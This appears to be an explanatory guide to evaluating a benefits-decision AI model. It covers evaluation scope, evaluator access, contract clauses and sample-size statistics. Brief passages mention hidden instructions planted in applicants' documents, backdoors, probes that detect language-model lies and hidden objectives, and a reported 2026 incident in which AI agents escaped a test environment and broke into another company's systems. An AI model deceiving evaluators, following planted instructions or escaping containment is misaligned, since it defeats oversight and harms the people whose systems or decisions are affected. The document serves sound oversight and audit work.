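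The period an evaluation covers can also change its result. New York's auditors began with July 2022 because ShotSpotter's contract score that month was its lowest of the fiscal year. But the police confirmed 20% of that month's alerts, the highest share in the eight months sampled. The benefits agency should use files from a full year, since August's applications may differ from January's. It should also specify which version of the assistant the firm tests.

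The last choice before setting the criteria is what to compare the system with. The New York auditors first compared how quickly police responded to ShotSpotter alerts with how quickly they responded to all critical emergency calls, including robberies, and ShotSpotter appeared to save about five minutes. When they compared the alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the saving fell to 1 minute 38 seconds.

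In the benefits example, a wrongful refusal rate of 2% is an improvement if the rate for caseworkers without the assistant is 3%, but not if it is 1.5%. The firm should therefore have caseworkers decide some of the same files without seeing a recommendation. It should also try a short program that compares income and savings with the legal limits and sends anything unclear to a caseworker. If the program works as well as the assistant, the agency has little reason to pay for a language model.

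### Where the criteria come from

Some criteria come from legal duties. Benefits law determines who is entitled to the money, so many files have a right answer. The law may also require the agency to give reasons for a refusal, and the firm can check whether those reasons match the file. Equality law is less helpful because, as in Barcelona, it often sets no threshold for differences between groups.

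The firm can also test the vendor's own claims, such as a claim that the assistant reads 98% of payslip figures correctly. The agency should insist on specific claims before it buys. But vendors choose what to make claims about, and an assistant that reads payslips perfectly could still misapply the rule on savings.

The agency therefore also needs a list of possible harms, with a maximum tolerable rate for each. For the assistant, these would include refusing eligible people, investigating honest ones and paying people who don't qualify. If 140,000 of the 200,000 yearly applicants are eligible, a 1% limit on wrongful refusals permits 1,400 a year.

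Accepting that number is a political decision, so neither the vendor nor the evaluator should make it. The head of the agency should set the limits after hearing from caseworkers and groups that represent applicants, and should publish them before testing starts. Otherwise the agency will be tempted to choose limits that the assistant has already met. Everyone involved also has to know whose job it is to set the limits. When New York's comptroller told the police to develop better performance standards for ShotSpotter, the department replied that the auditors had not recommended any.

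### Fixed criteria or an open investigation

Once the agency has settled its criteria, it could order a "criterion audit", as described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024). An independent auditor checks a system against published criteria, each specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. The client submits evidence, and the auditor verifies it and publishes the result for each criterion. This approach makes audits easier to repeat and compare. Lam and colleagues all work for a company that sells such audits, but they acknowledge that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce the audit to a checklist.

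They also describe a fault that such a checklist could miss. A hiring program might display candidates over several pages, and recruiters might mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who only compared the program's scores for men and women could overlook the effect of the page layout.

In an open investigation, evaluators look for faults that nobody has listed. They might read complaints, watch caseworkers and give the assistant unusual documents. The Dutch inspectors read the design documents as well as checking the calculations, which is how they discovered that OxRec's inputs had changed meaning. But an open investigation doesn't produce a reliable error rate, because evaluators look where they expect trouble. It also depends heavily on their skill, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

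Fear of liability may push evaluators towards narrow questions. An evaluator who declares the assistant fit for use may get the blame for any fault that appears later, while one who reports only that wrongful refusals stayed below 1% in the test files has much less to defend. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors without agreed standards may face liability for false assurance, so a cautious firm has good reason to prefer yes-or-no questions. This argument from incentives doesn't show how often firms narrow their work for this reason.

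Narrow questions are still useful because they are the easiest to enforce against a vendor. But readers may take "it met these five criteria" to mean "it works". The benefits agency should order both a narrow and an open evaluation and have the firm report them separately. The open part can end in a list of faults without an overall opinion, which gives the firm less reason to avoid awkward questions.

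### A prototype that combines the two

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process with elements of both. The evaluator first identifies the people involved with a system, including its leaders, developers, users and those it affects. The evaluator then interviews them about every stage, from why the system was built to how it is monitored in use, and collects the data, code and documents.

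The evaluator uses a grid of best practices to grade each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for how people did the work and how it turned out. The evaluator then gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means the evaluator did not get enough access to judge, and the others range from failing basic expectations to meeting best practice.

The researchers tried this on a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, which the agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people for one to two hours each. The tool's history was hard to reconstruct because three teams had worked on it in turn. One intended user wanted to know how the tool would affect people in need of housing but had no way of finding out. A purely statistical test could have missed both problems.

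The trial could not show whether the tool allocated housing well, because the researchers collected no data, performance results or documents. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. The trial was therefore a better test of the prototype as a guide to interviews than as a way to judge results. Its most useful lesson for the benefits agency is to start evaluating early, because staff leave and forget things, and mistakes in a system's purpose cost more to fix once the system is built.

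### Letting the evaluator widen the scope

A fixed scope can stop an evaluator from following up its most important finding. If the firm notices that the assistant misreads letters from one particular hospital, it should be able to check other hospitals without negotiating a new contract. The benefits agency could add this clause:

> If the evaluator finds signs of serious harm outside the scope, it may spend up to €45,000 from a reserve to investigate them. It must tell the agency, the vendor and the audit office within five working days. Neither the agency nor the vendor may veto the work. The evaluator will still report on the original questions on time, and may take up to 30 more days for the new ones. The audit office must approve any further time or money.

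New York's audit shows that widening an evaluation's scope can reveal more but also delay the results. The auditors planned to examine two months of alerts, but added six more because the confirmation rates were low. The rates in those months were lower still. After sending the police a draft in November 2023, the auditors redid the response-time analysis and calculated how long officers had spent on unconfirmed alerts. They sent the revised draft more than five months later, in May 2024. The contract was due to expire that December, and the police said there was no longer time to do the evaluation the auditors wanted before renewal. The auditors disagreed, pointing out that almost six months remained.

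The clause reduces this problem by keeping the original deadline for the original questions. The agency must still set aside €45,000 that could have paid for more planned tests. The extra results also need careful handling, because if the firm picks files that look suspicious, it will probably find a higher error rate in them than in the caseload as a whole.

### A scope for the benefits assistant

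An issue left out of the scope can still harm applicants. Each exclusion in this invented scope therefore either names who will deal with the issue or stops the agency from using the assistant where it arises.

| Item | What the scope says |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 of the assistant, including its model, standing instructions, scanner, search of old case notes and caseworker screen |
| Object | The assistant's recommendations, and caseworkers' decisions after seeing them |
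| Use | Recommending whether to grant, refuse or investigate new applications |
| Misuses to test | Accepting recommendations without reading the file; pasting explanations into refusal letters; hidden instructions in applicants' documents |
| Groups | Sex, age, disability, language of documents, self-employment |
| Period | Applications from the last full calendar year |
| Comparisons | Caseworkers without the assistant; a short program that applies the income and savings limits |
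| Legal criterion | The reasons given for each refusal match the file and the benefit rules |
| Vendor's claim | The assistant reads at least 98% of payslip figures correctly |
| Limits on harm, after the caseworker's decision | Wrongful refusals: 1% of eligible applicants overall and 1.5% in any group. Needless investigations: 2% of honest applicants. Wrongful awards: 3% of ineligible applicants |
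| Who sets the limits | The head of the agency, who publishes them before testing |
| Open investigation | Twenty working days for a tester and a welfare lawyer to look for other faults, with no overall opinion |
| Widening | The clause above |
| Excluded: renewals, appeals and other benefits | The agency may not use the assistant for these |
| Excluded: documents outside the ten most common languages | Caseworkers handle these files without the assistant |
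| Excluded: security of the vendor's computers | The government's cybersecurity office reviews this before launch |
| Excluded: debt, eviction and other long-term effects | The audit office commissions a study after one year of use |
| Excluded: whether the benefit rules are fair | Parliament decides this |

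## What the evaluator must be allowed to see

The evaluation of the benefits assistant covers caseworkers' decisions, differences between groups and the reasons given for refusals. The testing firm cannot examine all of that if it is only allowed to submit files and read the answers. The agency has to settle the firm's access before it signs with the vendor, because afterwards the vendor has little reason to offer more access.

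### Five levels of access

Suppose the assistant sometimes mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay and recommends refusing people who are entitled to the benefit. If the firm can only put questions to the assistant and read its answers, it can submit files, count the wrong recommendations, and check whether the result changes when the bonus is removed from a file. This gives an error rate for the files it submitted, but can't rule out faults that would only show up in files nobody thought to submit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that results at this level of access depend on the evaluator's questioning technique, and that such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

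Logs and records of past decisions show how often a mistake reaches applicants and how often caseworkers catch it. Galdón-Clavell found in the records of Barcelona's employment agency that candidates aged 55 and over were effectively absent from every stage, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The reason was not clear from the records. Staff may have filtered older candidates out, since the search platform lets them filter by age and sex, but nobody recorded which filters they used or whom the searches left out. Older people may also never have registered, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data.

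Training data and documentation may reveal a cause, such as the vendor's examples including hardly any payslips with bonuses. They can also show whether the vendor trained the assistant on the files the firm plans to test it with, which would make it look better than it is. But documents record what the vendor meant to do, so the firm still has to test. Many vendors also write down very little. Of the 39 FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read, 22 got the lowest score for disclosing training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Evaluators of the most capable models rarely if ever receive training data or even basic documentation, according to Brundage and colleagues.

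An evaluator with access to a model's internals can see the billions of numbers that make it up and the intermediate results it calculates before it answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team with a model's internals and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. But an evaluator cannot tell from the internals alone how many applicants lose money, because that also depends on the applicants' files and on the caseworkers.

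Interviews with the people who built and use the system can't produce an error rate, but they can sometimes save the firm weeks. An engineer may remember telling the assistant to treat every amount on a payslip as monthly, and caseworkers may already have learned to ignore its advice on bonuses. Because people forget things and protect themselves, the firm should check what they say against the logs.

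Many proposals describe access as "black-box", "grey-box" or "white-box", but "grey-box" is ambiguous. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, instructions and records of the system's actions, but not to the model's internals. Charnock's team also counts limited access to those internals as grey-box. A contract should therefore list the items the evaluator will get.

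### How much more access helps

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by building artificial auditors. Each was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to perform one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries were available to it, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except for the smallest probes. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can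 collect without that access.

Access to the model's internals mattered much more when the developer cheated by passing off the model's response to one query as its response to another. The researchers scored probes by the chance that they would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the probes' size or the number of queries. Including the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05.

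The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to any internal layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But even with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on.

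These results come from a laboratory. The models in the first two tasks had five inputs each, while the benefits assistant reads whole letters. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, and they did not test the value of logs, documents, training data or interviews. Still, their results suggest that the benefits agency should bargain for queries first. Its limits on wrongful refusals concern what comes out of the system, so thousands of extra test files will probably help the firm more than a look at the model's internals. The firm would need deeper access if it suspected the vendor of answering test queries with something other than the assistant that caseworkers use. (A model that itself behaves differently under test is a separate problem.)

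### What American contracts must include

OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires US federal agencies to write some access into their contracts. It applies to contracts put out to tender on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not cover ordinary commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors.

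For any independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will process in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because the vendor could then tune the product to the test. Keeping the data secret is difficult when the model runs on the vendor's computers, since every test file passes through them. The contract should therefore forbid the vendor from storing or studying those files, and the evaluator should use new ones next time.

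Vendors must also give agencies the access and time they need to complete an independent evaluation. The memo sets no minimum for either, so a vendor could offer two weeks of queries and claim that this is sufficient.

As a fallback, the agency may let the vendor run the tests. The agency must monitor them closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce. A second tester would need the files, the model version, its standing instructions, every answer and the marking rules, not just an accuracy score of 97%. The vendor would also have to keep that version of the model available. The fallback also gives the vendor the test data, which defeats the purpose of keeping it secret.

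The contract must describe how the vendor tests its product, and may not stop the agency from sharing those methods or the results internally. This lets one office warn another about a bad product. But OMB's memo doesn't give outside evaluators a right to publish the results or applicants a right to see them. It also doesn't expressly give evaluators access to logs, training data or the vendor's engineers. OMB tells agencies to get enough information from vendors for the impact assessment of a high-impact system, and otherwise mostly encourages them to ask for documentation. An agency can negotiate for more, but a vendor with several other customers may refuse.

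### Trade secrets

Vendors have reason to fear losing trade secrets even when an evaluator can only query the system. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary query access to work out features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation.

Evaluators can work in a secure room, physical or virtual, where they can examine the system but cannot take it away. Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted a virtual version for AI evaluation, according to the UK government. However, the owner of the room may also control the investigation. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from METR then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators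 had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI, they say, could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

A cheaper option is a confidentiality agreement, under which the evaluator sees the material and promises not to reveal it. The contract must name what is secret, such as source code and standing instructions, because a promise to protect "all information obtained" would also prevent the evaluator from reporting the error rate.

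Cryptography can replace some of the access an evaluator would otherwise need. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation, in which a computer produces evidence of what software it ran. The benefits agency could use this to check that the vendor tested the same version that caseworkers use, without seeing the model. Attestation can't show that the version treats applicants fairly or that caseworkers oversee it properly, and the paper acknowledges both limits.

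### Applicants' files

The agency must also protect applicants' privacy, because they did not send in details of their families and health for a testing firm to read. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies admit researchers to secure environments, as statistical agencies do for sensitive data about individuals. The firm would then work with real files on the agency's computers and take away only totals. This is slow because the agency must approve and install every tool the firm brings. The firm also plans to mark answers with another company's language model, but sending applicants' letters to that company would create a new privacy risk, so it needs a model that runs inside the secure environment.

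Masking is easier, because the agency replaces names, addresses and account numbers and the firm can work in its own office. But if the assistant treats people differently because of their names or neighbourhoods, masking hides the fault. Missing details caused a similar problem in Barcelona, where 24% of the records Galdón-Clavell received did not give the candidate's gender. Masking also doesn't fully protect people, since a letter about a rare illness in a small village may identify its writer without a name.

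Synthetic files describe people who don't exist, so the firm can share them freely. It also knows the right answer because it wrote the case. But invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones, which may include a photographed bank statement with part of the last line missing. The firm should therefore use synthetic files for controlled comparisons, such as the same application under two different names, and measure error rates on real files in the secure environment.

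### When the agency refuses

Agencies can withhold records even from an audit office with a legal right to them. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which placed teams in federal agencies and sought access to the agencies' computer systems. GAO spent 18 months examining six agencies to find out which systems the teams could use and whether security rules had protected the data. The audit covered data security rather than AI, but an AI evaluator would need similar records.

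GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four of the six agencies said their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not supply enough information to establish what team members could do in those systems, such as whether they could change data. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not say which systems their teams could use. Only three of the six agencies provided any information about safeguards, and it was incomplete. The Department of Education, for example, produced signed security rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

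The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). The Bureau also complained of an undue burden. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). One was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose top lawyer doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member).

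GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its right to the records. It had routinely obtained such information before, including from these agencies, and had to meet the same confidentiality requirements as the agency heads. But the audit ended without the evidence, so GAO could conclude only that Congress and the public lacked assurance that the data was safe, not that anybody had misused it.

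GAO learned more where it got records. In April 2026 it reported that the Treasury's payments bureau had not fully applied its security controls, and that as a result a DOGE team member had failed to secure some information. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO checked logs and found no sign-ins by DOGE staff between 16 April and 25 July 2025. However, a whistleblower had alleged that DOGE staff got into the Board's systems after arriving in March, before that period began. A Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) describes a government finding that the agency had deleted records that would have shown any access. A right to see logs is of little use to an evaluator if the agency may delete them first.

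### An access clause for the benefits agency

The agency could put these invented terms into its contracts with both the vendor and the testing firm:

For 90 days, the evaluator may submit up to 50,000 files to the version of the assistant that caseworkers will use, and the vendor may not store these files, study them or train on them. The agency must make last year's applications and decisions available in a secure room. It must also log every recommendation, the version that produced it and the caseworker's decision, and keep the logs for five years. Within ten working days of a request, the vendor must show the evaluator the standing instructions, the update history, its own test results and a description of the training data. The evaluator may interview the vendor's engineers and the agency's caseworkers without their managers present. If the assistant's answers in testing differ from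 those caseworkers receive by more than chance can explain, the vendor must prove which version produced each, and the evaluator may then examine the model on the vendor's premises. The evaluator must keep personal data, source code and standing instructions confidential, but may disclose findings, error rates and refusals of access. Anyone who refuses access must give written reasons within five working days. The audit office decides whether the reasons are valid, and the evaluator publishes every refusal. The agency may not start using the assistant until the evaluator has received everything the audit office requires.

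The last term gives the evaluator leverage that GAO lacked. The benefits agency and its vendor both lose time if they hold back records before launch, whereas DOGE's teams already had their access while GAO waited for answers. For later evaluations, the audit office would need another penalty, such as withholding part of the vendor's yearly fee.

If the vendor built the assistant on another company's model, it may never have seen the training data and so may be unable to meet the third term in full. The agency should require bidders to state in their offers which documents they cannot supply. If the best bidder cannot supply some of them, the firm will need more test files to look for faults that the documents might have revealed.

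## How many tests support which conclusion

The access clause lets the testing firm submit up to 50,000 files, but someone has to work out the correct answer for each file the firm marks. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 files take 1,000 hours. The benefits agency therefore needs to know how many files it would take to support the conclusion it wants to draw.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the firm picks 300 of last year's applications at random and the assistant gets all of them right. The assistant might still fail on one file in 200, and the firm might have been lucky. To find out how bad the assistant could be, call its true failure rate *p*. The chance of a correct answer on one file is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The worst rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which a clean run this long would happen only 5%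 of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system is tested on n cases and never fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They give it for samples of more than 30.

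If the assistant processes 300 test files without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 3/300, or 1%, of applications. That could still mean up to 2,000 failures a year. "95% confident" means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 files without a failure would occur less than one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean files needed | Failures a year at that rate |
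|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 200 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 20 |

Marking 30,000 files would take six people about a year. If the assistant fails on some files, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One failure in 300 files therefore raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes independent cases, two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure, as O’Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Fifty payslips that one employer printed from the same template are closer to one test than to fifty. The probability also changes when the vendor updates the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version of the software that produced them, so the count of tests restarts from zero after an update.

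The bound can mislead when it is used to compare two options. Suppose the assistant gets all 100 files right, which gives a bound of 3%, while caseworkers make 40 mistakes in 2,000 files, or 2%. The assistant looks worse although it made no mistakes, because the comparison sets its worst plausible error rate against the caseworkers' most likely one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to deliberately cautious estimates in general, because they can lead to bad decisions later. The agency can avoid the problem by having both decide the same files and comparing their estimated error rates, with a margin of error for each.

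### Small groups

A sample large enough for the whole caseload may be far too small for a group within it. If self-employed applicants make up 4% of a 3,000-file sample, the firm has 120 of their files. If the assistant makes no errors on the sample, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for applicants overall but 2.5% for the self-employed.

The agency's scope allows wrongful refusals of at most 1.5% of eligible applicants in any group. Only eligible applicants can be wrongly refused, and they make up about 70% of all applicants, so only about 84 of the 120 files count. Even if the assistant wrongly refused none of them, the upper bound on its rate would be 3.6%, which is too high to show that it met the limit. Showing that would take 200 files from eligible people in the group, with no wrongful refusals. The firm should therefore draw extra files from small groups and give those files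 less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

Finding a difference between two groups takes many more files. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 8% of eligible self-employed people and 5% of everyone else. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (statisticians call this 80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

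*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 8% and 5%, the test needs about 1,060 eligible people per group. If the larger group has 2,900 people, the smaller one needs only about 750. Halving the gap to 1.5 points, with rates of 6.5% and 5%, requires about 3,800 per group.

With 120 self-employed people, the firm would detect the gap between 8% and 5% only about one time in five. An evaluator who then reports "no significant difference between groups" has told the agency almost nothing about whether a difference exists. The report should give the margin of error for each group so readers can see how large a difference the test could have missed.

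Official statistics have the same problem. American states audit random samples of the unemployment claims they refuse. In 2025 the Department of Labor circulated an example report for an invented "State ZZ", in which 128 audited refusals for insufficient earnings gave an error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points. Among 131 refusals based on how the worker lost the job, one error gave a rate of 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 points, so the range starts below zero. The formula for that margin works badly when there are very few errors. By the method above, one error in 131 cases is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%.

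Real states' figures can be just as uncertain. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that Georgia wrongly refused 34.81% of the people it turned down for insufficient earnings. That figure is based on 146 cases, so it could be off by about eight percentage points either way. It is still clearly higher than the national rate of 11.26%. But one line in the breakdown of Georgia's cases gives a rate of 33.63% based on two people.

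Margins like these matter most when money depends on the result. From October 2027, a US state's measured error rate in food aid will help determine how much of the cost the state pays. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* argues that the samples are too small for such narrow payment bands, so luck will substantially affect how much states pay.

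### False alarms when fraud is rare

The assistant also recommends whom to investigate. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 applicants are committing fraud, and the assistant flags 90% of the fraudulent applicants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,900 | 11,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 188,100 | 188,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

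Of the 11,700 people flagged, 1,800 (15%) are committing fraud. The other 9,900 are false alarms, and the assistant also misses 200 real cases. It classifies 189,900 of the 200,000 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, compared with 99% for a program that never flagged anybody.

The scope allows needless investigations of at most 2% of honest applicants. If the assistant met that limit and caught 90% of the fraud, it would flag 5,760 people, and 31% of them would be committing fraud. Most would be honest because honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

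A vendor can make the same assistant look much better by testing it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest files. With 1,000 of each, the original version would flag 900 fraudulent files and 50 honest ones, so the vendor could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct. An official reading such a figure should ask what share of the test files were fraudulent. The agency can redo the table using the share of fraud in its own files, but that share is a guess if nobody has checked a random sample.

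Misses are also hard to measure when fraud is rare. A random sample of 3,000 files contains about 30 fraudulent ones. If the assistant flags 27 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The firm could add files from past fraud convictions, but those are cases that were caught, and the assistant may do worse on cleverer fraud.

### Chance findings

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce false alarms if the firm runs it often enough. Suppose the agency treats every group equally, and the firm makes 20 comparisons of wrongful refusals across the characteristics in the scope (sex, age, disability, language and self-employment). The firm should still expect one "significant" difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the firm also compares investigations and wrongful awards, it will make 60 comparisons and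 should expect about three false findings.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. This reduces false alarms but raises the number of people needed per group from 1,060 to about 2,000. An approach that needs fewer people is to choose two or three main comparisons in advance and treat any other striking difference as a lead that the firm must confirm on new files.

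The firm should publish this plan, including the sample size, the main measures and how it will treat unreadable files, before it sees any results. Without a plan, a vendor can emphasize whichever measure came out well, and a critic can emphasize whichever came out badly. Either can do this without being dishonest, because people easily convince themselves that the measure with the interesting result was always the important one.

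The plan should also limit repeat attempts. An assistant that fails on 1% of files has about a 5% chance of getting 300 right in a row. If the vendor may ask for a new sample after each failed attempt, the same assistant has about a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The report should therefore list every attempt, including those on earlier versions.

### Past decisions as an answer key

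All these calculations assume that the firm knows the correct decision for each file. The obvious source is the agency's own decisions from last year, most of which nobody checked. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals of American unemployment claims over the past ten years were improper.

Suppose the benefits agency refused 60,000 people last year, was wrong about one in ten of them, and made no wrongful awards. An assistant that copied every old decision would score 100% against the agency's records while repeating 6,000 wrongful refusals, whereas one that decided every case correctly would score 97% because it would disagree with the records 6,000 times. A buyer who relied on these scores would choose the assistant that repeated the agency's errors.

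Fraud records are also incomplete because investigators find fraud only where they look. If they mostly investigated self-employed people, most of the fraud on record is by self-employed people, and everyone they never investigated counts as honest. If an assistant correctly flags an employee who committed fraud but was never investigated, the test counts that as a false alarm.

### Building a reference set

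The firm needs a reference set, a collection of files whose correct answers it has good reason to trust. One way to build it is double review, in which two benefits specialists decide each file separately, without seeing the old decision or the assistant's recommendation, and a third settles disagreements. Two specialists who attended the same training course may share mistakes, just as an evaluator that uses the vendor's model may share that model's mistakes. Neither specialist can spot a fact that is missing from the file.

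Even a small error rate in the answer key matters when the agency is checking for a 1% limit. If the key is wrong on 2% of 3,000 files, a perfect assistant will appear to fail on 60 of them. Evaluators often respond by re-examining the files where the assistant and the key disagree. This removes the 60 false failures but misses every file on which the assistant and the reviewers made the same mistake, so the measured error rate is then too low. The firm should also re-examine a random sample of the files where the assistant and the key agree.

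Reviewers also need protection from anyone with an interest in the score. In US food aid, states review about 50,000 cases a year and federal staff re-review about half, according to GAO. The federal agency in charge visited eight states between April and December 2015 and found biased procedures in all of them. Its memo *SNAP QC Update* describes states softening errors in the random sample before reporting them, sometimes by sending the cases to special committees. Federal re-review evidently did not prevent this. The agency picked these eight states because their data looked risky, so other states may have been more honest.

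Random audits can collect evidence that is not in the case file. In the American unemployment programme, states draw random samples of paid and refused claims every week for independent state investigators to audit, according to the Department of Labor. For refused claims, investigators conduct new interviews and collect new evidence, which can reveal, for example, that an employer reported the wrong wages. This costs much more per case than reading a file. The investigators also check only the ground on which the state refused the claim, so a worker wrongly refused for misconduct may still have earned too little to qualify. The audits leave out people who gave up before the agency made a decision.

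Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. California's audits found errors in 97.45% of refusals for insufficient earnings, but only 25.58% of those refusals were improper. Most of the errors were procedural, such as failing to check a different period of earnings when doing so would not have changed the outcome.

Appeals are the easiest test cases to obtain, since the agency already has the rulings. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 people refused last year appealed, and 2,400 won. If the tribunal was right, at least 4% of all refusals were wrong. But the 40% success rate cannot be applied to the other 54,000 people, who may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill or spoken the language too poorly to appeal. The agency can therefore use successful appeals as difficult test cases, but they are nearly useless for estimating the overall error rate.

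For the benefits assistant, the firm could use double review for all 3,000 files and pay for full audits of a random 300, including calls to applicants and employers. The audits would show how often the reviewers had been wrong, and the firm could use that to adjust its error rates. If the audits overturned none of the 300 answers, the answer key could still be wrong on up to 1% of files, by the rule of three.

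### Very low failure rates

The number of clean files required rises quickly toward the bottom of the table. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean files, or fifteen years of the agency's applications. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this problem decades ago.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

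Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, an assistant that got all of a year's 200,000 files right would have about an even chance of getting through the next year without a mistake.

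They also point out that fixing faults improves reliability by less and less, because the most common faults show up first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would rule out. A good development method is weak evidence on its own. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, their formula gives the chance of another success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, far short of near-certainty.

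One reply is that the argument depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that run slowly in use but quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The benefits assistant is more like this than like a flight computer, since the firm can feed it a year's applications in far less than a year. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also check whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, and say that the limit is then how far testers can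 trust the answer key.

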